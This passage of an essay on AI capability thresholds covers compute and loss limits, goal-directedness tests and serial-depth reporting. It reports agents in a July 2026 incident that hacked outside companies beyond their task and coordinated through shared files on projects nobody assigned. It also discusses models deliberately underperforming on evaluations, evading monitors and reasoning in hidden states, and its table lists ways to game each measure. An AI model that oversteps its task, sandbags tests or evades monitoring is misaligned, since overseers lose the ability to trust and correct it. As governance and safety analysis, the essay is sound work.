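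The formula can also fail for a model that underperforms on purpose. If the model holds back on the separate skill tests, its achievable performance looks lower, so its goal-directedness looks higher. If it holds back only on the full task, it looks less goal-directed, although it may be pursuing a different goal effectively.

Looking inside a model might help with this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in mazes of different sizes. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the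 key.

They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If this worked reliably, evaluators could distinguish a model that had misread the maze from one that was pursuing a different goal. But the study covers one fairly small model in mazes it could see in full, and hidden goals in real work may be much harder to detect.

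### What depth and complexity add

None of these experiments used logical depth, and adding it would probably not help much. A chess endgame table appears to be deep, but it only stores answers. A few lines of code that look up the best move turn it into a player that pursues a win and gets one from every won position, whatever the opponent does, yet those lines add almost no depth.

Agency doesn't require a complex system either. A short route-planning program can head for a target in any maze and find a new path whenever a door closes. Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat, which is simpler still, as a borderline case, because "keep the room near this temperature" and "heat when it is too cold" are about equally simple descriptions of its behavior.

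Sunehag notes that a relentlessly persistent system can succeed despite low *grasp* (the performance it reaches at each work budget). In the July 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's agents sometimes recognised that hacking an outside company was outside the scope of their task, but this very rarely restrained them.

Complexity is more useful for comparing explanations of behaviour. A mechanical description of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, requires a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues cite the network as one that invites explanation in terms of goals, even without search.

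Program length alone still can't separate agents from devices. If the device descriptions include every possible program, some of those programs contain a general planner and a goal. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the agent description can never be much more than 1,000 bits shorter than the best device description, however long the system keeps pursuing its goal. On a reference machine with a planner built in, the limit could be only a few bits, and no system would look clearly like an agent.

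Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing device descriptions for running time as well as length, since planning takes a lot of computation. This is the best argument for including something like depth in a measure of agency. But if agent descriptions are not penalized for the computation used in planning, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty on complicated goals. The result would depend on the size of that penalty, and their experiments with simple devices don't show how large it should be.

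### Coordination as a deep task

Depth may be more relevant to groups of agents. Sunehag argues that organising a group can be a deep task even when the group's work is simple. For example, two programs might each receive one bit and have to report together whether the bits differ. A single program with both bits needs 5 operations. Two programs with fixed roles, one sending its bit and the other reporting, need 13. Without roles, both send and both report, which takes 18. Choosing roles takes 3 extra operations once and saves 5 on every later task.

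Finding the right roles can take much more work than using them. Suppose each of n workers can do exactly one of n jobs, and the only way to learn whether a worker can do a job is to have the worker try it. In the worst case, any fixed procedure needs at least n(n − 1)/2 trials, which is 45 for 10 workers and 4,950 for 100. Once the group has recorded the assignments, it can handle a request for any job with one action. If k workers leave and their replacements fill the same jobs in an unknown order, the group may need another k(k − 1)/2 trials.

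According to Sunehag, this organisational work can also create goals that no user assigned, including keeping the group going. In the July incident, agents in hundreds of separate runs used shared files as message boards. After reading other agents' notes, some abandoned their own tasks and joined collective projects. Testing each agent separately might miss this kind of agency, because the notes that redirected the agents were in files shared across runs.

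To measure how much work coordination takes, evaluators could give the same task to a group with its stored roles and notes, to the same group without them, and to a single system with all the group's information. All three would need the same access, storage and computing limits, and the evaluators would have to count messages, supervision and checking as work. In the two-bit example, coordination adds 8 operations compared with a single program, and stored roles save 5. For real agents, the measured amounts of work would again be only upper bounds.

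Sunehag cites one estimate for real agents, from Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's published results on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. Four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. These figures also include duplicated work, so they don't isolate the tokens used for coordination.

High token use wouldn't show that a group has goals of its own, since a badly organised group also wastes tokens. Evaluators would have to test whether a shared goal predicts the group's behaviour better than its members' assigned tasks do. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that when each agent's best action depends on what the others do, exact calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. It may be easier to treat the whole group as one system, replace some of its members or give them new tasks, and see whether the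 group returns to the same project that nobody assigned.

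## What each measure can do in a capability threshold

A measure can be useful in a capability threshold even if it ranks models by danger or agency only roughly. A threshold involves three decisions, and different mistakes are acceptable in each. Before training, someone decides which developers must undergo examination. During development, the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need new tests. After testing, the developer or a regulator decides whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

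Examining or retesting a harmless model takes some time and money, so the measures that trigger these steps can be crude as long as they rarely miss a dangerous model. Deciding on safeguards is harder because underestimating and overestimating a model's danger both have serious consequences. In the table, a measure errs low if it makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

| Measure | When someone can compute it | Decision it can inform | Usual error | How to game it |
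|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before training, counted during it | Whom to examine | Low as algorithms improve, high for inefficient models | Learn from another developer's model, or leave stages out of the count |
| Opaque serial depth | Before training, from the design | Whom to examine, but only for hidden reasoning | High, because it is an upper bound | Classify hidden steps as readable |
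| Pretraining loss | During and after pretraining | When to retest | Low, because it misses later training | Change the learning rate, the training objective or the text format |
| Compute-equivalent gain | After testing an enhancement on a family of models | When to retest | Either way, depending on the test | Pick a test on which the enhancement helps little |
| Capability index | Once a model can take benchmarks | When to retest | Low for specialised models, high for models trained towards benchmarks | Hold back, or use a weak test setup |
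| Questions graded by complexity | Once a model can answer questions | A cross-check on the index | Low if the model refuses or holds back | Fail on purpose |
| Tests of a dangerous ability at several budgets | After each main stage of training | Whether to add safeguards | Low, because a better prompt or more tokens might succeed | Hold back, or stop at a small budget |
| Compute needed to restore a skill | After training, by training a copy further | Whether to add safeguards, especially before releasing weights | Low, because a cheaper method may exist | Use poor training examples |
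| Epiplexity | After training on the data | Which data to look at more closely | Either way, because it ignores what the data is about | Split the data into small batches |
| Logical depth, sophistication, effective complexity | Never, for a frontier model | None | Unknown | Not applicable |

Training compute and serial depth are the only measures available before training starts, and neither measures a skill. Tests of dangerous abilities measure skills, but their results come too late to decide whether a training run should go ahead. Benchmarks and computational measures are therefore direct alternatives only for deciding when to retest a model, and a developer can use several triggers for that at once.

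### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which developers to examine. A developer can estimate it from a training plan by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That model would be above the EU AI Act's threshold and below California's. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But the developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk,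 and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less compute. The Commission can also amend the figure without a new law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

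Both laws count fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Improvements that take little compute are harder for a compute threshold to catch. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied used less than a tenth of the original training compute, although many improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

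California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP may already be too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, according to a disclosure that *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says includes reinforcement learning, so counting the later training stages wouldn't bring those models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still exceed it, because the disclosure was only about "most" models. If they do, the law still applies to the models that matter most, though perhaps not for long. All of these models probably exceed the EU's threshold.

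In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argued that compute correlates with capability, is easy to quantify, is available early and can be checked by outsiders, and that no other proposed measure combines these advantages. They thought models above the threshold should get closer scrutiny, including evaluations, and that regulators should choose safeguards based on the results, not on compute alone.

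Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold. Hooker cited Llama-3 8B, which outperformed the older and much larger Falcon 180B. By the usual estimate, the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute to train. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds over time and combining compute with other information to measure risk.

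Caputo (2025) added in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several jurisdictions were based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pretraining has since sped up again, at least at OpenAI, so the worry that it was reaching its limits looks premature. Caputo's point about the laws still holds, because reasoning training added a lot of capability for little compute.

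These objections are stronger against using compute to clear a model than against using it to select models for examination. Heim and Koessler would accept that a model above the threshold may be harmless. The problem is a dangerous model below the threshold, which becomes more likely every year as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that compute falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. If it falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same drop will take one year.

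### How many models a threshold catches

A compute threshold would have to fall over time to keep catching the same ability, but the growing number of models above it gives regulators a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals), with more models added each year than the year before. The forecast may be somewhat high if outsiders have overestimated the compute used for other companies' models, as they did with Claude.

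Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. That would be a manageable workload.

However, a relative threshold eventually exempts training runs as large as those it once covered. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, another run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP will fall below the threshold after about 17 months. The resulting model would be at least as dangerous as the earlier one, and probably more capable because of better algorithms. Society may have adapted by then, for example by patching the flaws that such models can find, but the threshold would rise whether or not it had. Regulators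 would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator that can examine only a few models and wants to find new abilities. A fixed threshold is better at catching known abilities as they spread to more developers, provided the regulator lowers it as algorithms improve and can examine the extra models.

### Developers' thresholds and retesting rules

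Developers define thresholds by what someone could do with a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards. It gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Controlled studies with novices are one way to test for this ability.

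The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's framework also sets critical capability levels for each kind of risk.

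These definitions contain no FLOP counts or benchmark scores, so evaluators have to decide which test results count as reaching a level. This can be difficult. For example, a model that completes a simulated attack on an undefended network three times in ten may or may not count as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Still, these definitions make clear what the tests should detect, which a limit on loss or compute does not.

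All three companies once used increases in compute to decide when to retest their models. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. Anthropic's original policy required them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase in its first framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits, so that improvements in fine-tuning would eventually be tested too.

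The companies have since moved away from these multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the kinds of new systems and changes that call for an evaluation. Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold rule with regular tests meant to give early warning. Anthropic kept the fourfold figure in its October 2024 policy as one sign that a model was notably more capable, but its February 2026 version relies on regular risk reports. Developers now have more discretion over when to test, and outsiders have no simple number for checking whether a test is overdue.

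The old multiples were less precise than they looked, because the time between tests under the same rule could vary with the developer's estimate of algorithmic progress. If a developer increases its training compute fivefold a year and counts only that growth, a fourfold increase takes about ten months. If it also assumes that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, the increase takes about four months.

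### An enhancement that skips the interval

Suppose a developer has to retest whenever effective compute grows fourfold, and has just tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The developer then gives the model a search engine and a code interpreter. Without these tools, a model would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training to do as well on the tasks the developer cares about, so the tools have a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

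In effect, the model has passed the whole interval in an afternoon. But its training compute is still 10^25 FLOP and its pretraining loss hasn't changed, so a rule based only on training would not require a new test.

The gap can be larger if the developer adds the tools late in the interval. It might train the model up to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of the next test, and then add them. The finished system would perform like one trained with 19.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than two intervals beyond the last test. To allow for delays, Anthropic's original policy aimed to set off its warning signs at a sixfold margin of effective compute below the dangerous level. The tools alone would use up most of that margin, and the total increase since the last test, 19.5-fold, is more than three times the margin.

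A time limit helps only a little. If enhancements improve efficiency threefold a year on average, as Anthropic informally estimated, six months of them multiply efficiency by about 1.7. That is well within a fourfold interval, but improvement also comes in sudden jumps, and a single tool can produce years of average improvement at once.

Adding compute-equivalent gains to the count would catch this case in principle, but the developer would have to test the enhancement to measure the gain, and could just test the dangerous ability directly instead. A simpler rule is to retest whenever the model gets new tools, a new kind of training or a much larger token budget, and to keep compute, loss and index scores as additional triggers. Having several triggers helps. For example, OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to o1 added little training compute and left the loss unchanged, but raised the index score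 by about 15 points.

### The proposal to limit loss

Pretraining loss could also be used to stop a training run, rather than just trigger a test, as under the common limits that Pachocki proposed in November 2026. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage. The industry would start with one limit and state what concrete progress developers must make before crossing it, such as developing a successor to the systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. It would then set other limits.

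Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be and warns that nobody may be testing for them. He also expects the main ways of auditing a model's alignment to work less well by then. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a log-perplexity of 0.732 in November. If the 2026 trend for released models continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. That would leave little time to agree on a limit, let alone develop a replacement for today's monitors.

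Supporters consider loss a better measure than compute because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure for pacing but preferred it to compute. Cotra called loss a natural measure to track and set limits around.

Davidmanheim objects that the same loss figure would mean different things at different companies. Suppose two models compress a file equally well, each with a total loss of 2,100. One splits the file into 3,000 tokens and the other into 4,000, so their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.525. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.60 per token would stop only the second. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected limit would stop its models sooner. Correcting for tokenizers, as Ivanov did, would remove this distortion.

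### What a limit at 0.89 would have stopped

A limit on loss has to be a floor that models may not go below, because lower loss means better prediction. A floor of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876, and allowed o3, which has a loss of 0.902, even though o3 has the higher capability score.

No floor on loss alone could have stopped o3 while allowing GPT-4.5. A floor below 0.876 allows both models, one between 0.876 and 0.902 stops only GPT-4.5, and one above 0.902 stops both.

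The result looks more reasonable if the limit is meant to cover what a developer could build next. OpenAI might have made something stronger than o3 by giving GPT-4.5's base model the same reasoning training. Kaplan, as Faisal quotes him, thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. If he is right, a low loss is a good reason to test a model, but a high loss doesn't justify skipping the tests.

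### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan mainly worries that if a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the reasoning. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Faisal adds that a cap could favour smaller base models with heavier training afterwards.

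*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also use a pause in pretraining to look for better training methods. They could then move faster once the limit was lifted.

It is uncertain how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Ivanov estimated that open models with the same loss gained 6.9 index points a year, mostly because later training improved, compared with 13.3 a year for the best open models overall. If closed models followed the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the pace, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75% of the current speed. A ten-point gain would take about 17 months instead of nine. But Ivanov's data come from a period with no cap, and developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

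The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, judged the idea more favourably than Kaplan did. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which developers train no models with lower loss for at least a few months. They concluded that this would be good, but less good than other proposals for slowing down.

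Larsen and colleagues were most concerned about *overhang*, progress that builds up unused and can then take effect quickly. If researchers made pretraining three times as efficient during a pause, the next run could get the benefit of three times as much compute as soon as the pause ended or one company broke the agreement. Developers outside the agreement could also get the methods through theft or leaks. They would therefore prefer a rule that also limits research into better pretraining algorithms. They acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that a delay can still be worthwhile if the extra time outweighs the faster progress later.

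They also think auditors could catch the most obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities. Cases are harder when nobody can say whether a change counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, but doing so could also raise the model's reported loss.

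On Kaplan's concern, Larsen and colleagues expect the benefit of establishing any real standard to outweigh the extra effort that would go into later training. But they also find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit on loss. If that is right, the limit might delay the most dangerous step only slightly, and their case for it would depend heavily on developers adding other restrictions soon afterwards.

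### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan proposes three other measures: the general capability of the finished model, for example its score on a capability index; how well the model can evade monitoring; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal presents these as replacing a limit on loss, but 凤凰网 reports that developers would track them alongside it. The second account fits better with Kaplan's statement that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks of loss.

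A combined rule would have handled the two OpenAI models better. If developers had to stop for closer examination when loss fell below 0.89 or the index rose above 145, both models would have met the rule, GPT-4.5 through its loss and o3 through its index score of 149. Combining measures produces more false alarms, which are acceptable when the rule triggers an examination but hard to justify when it triggers a ban.

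Kaplan's measures also have weaknesses that loss doesn't. An index score is available only after most of the training is over, so a threshold based on it can delay a model's use but can't stop the developer from creating the model. A model could deliberately do badly on tests of whether it can evade monitors. And it's hard to say how much AI speeds up research unless you know how fast the same researchers would have worked without it.

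Anthropic has started to publish figures related to the last of these in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Such access would make any of these limits more credible, including one on loss, because the numbers are easiest to distort from inside the company.

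Kaplan connects the measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. The wait would give evaluators time to run tests that can't start until training ends, which would partly make up for index scores arriving late. It would have to be long enough for tests with large token budgets, since a single hard task can take a group of agents days.

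### Reporting serial depth before training

Another proposal is for developers to report a planned model's opaque serial depth before training it. An auditor could check the figure from the developer's plans, without test results.

Since no open model that reasons in writing exceeds about 17,000 by Sheffield and colleagues' method, a regulator might ask developers to explain any value above 34,000. An ordinary 80-layer model would stay below that threshold even if it ran its layers four times per token. If it instead reasoned for 1,000 steps in hidden states, it would exceed the threshold about 200-fold, so the threshold's exact value would matter little for detecting that change.

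A high figure should prompt questions about monitoring rather than an automatic ban. The developer might show that most of the depth comes from harmless arithmetic, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or that people can read the intermediate states, as Google's researchers argue for DiffusionGemma. If it can show neither, evaluators would know before training that the model's written reasoning may not reveal how it plans an attack, and they could ask for other safeguards in advance. A model with a low figure would still need tests for hacking and other dangerous skills. The developer would also have to report again if it changed its plan, since it could add hidden reasoning after pretraining.
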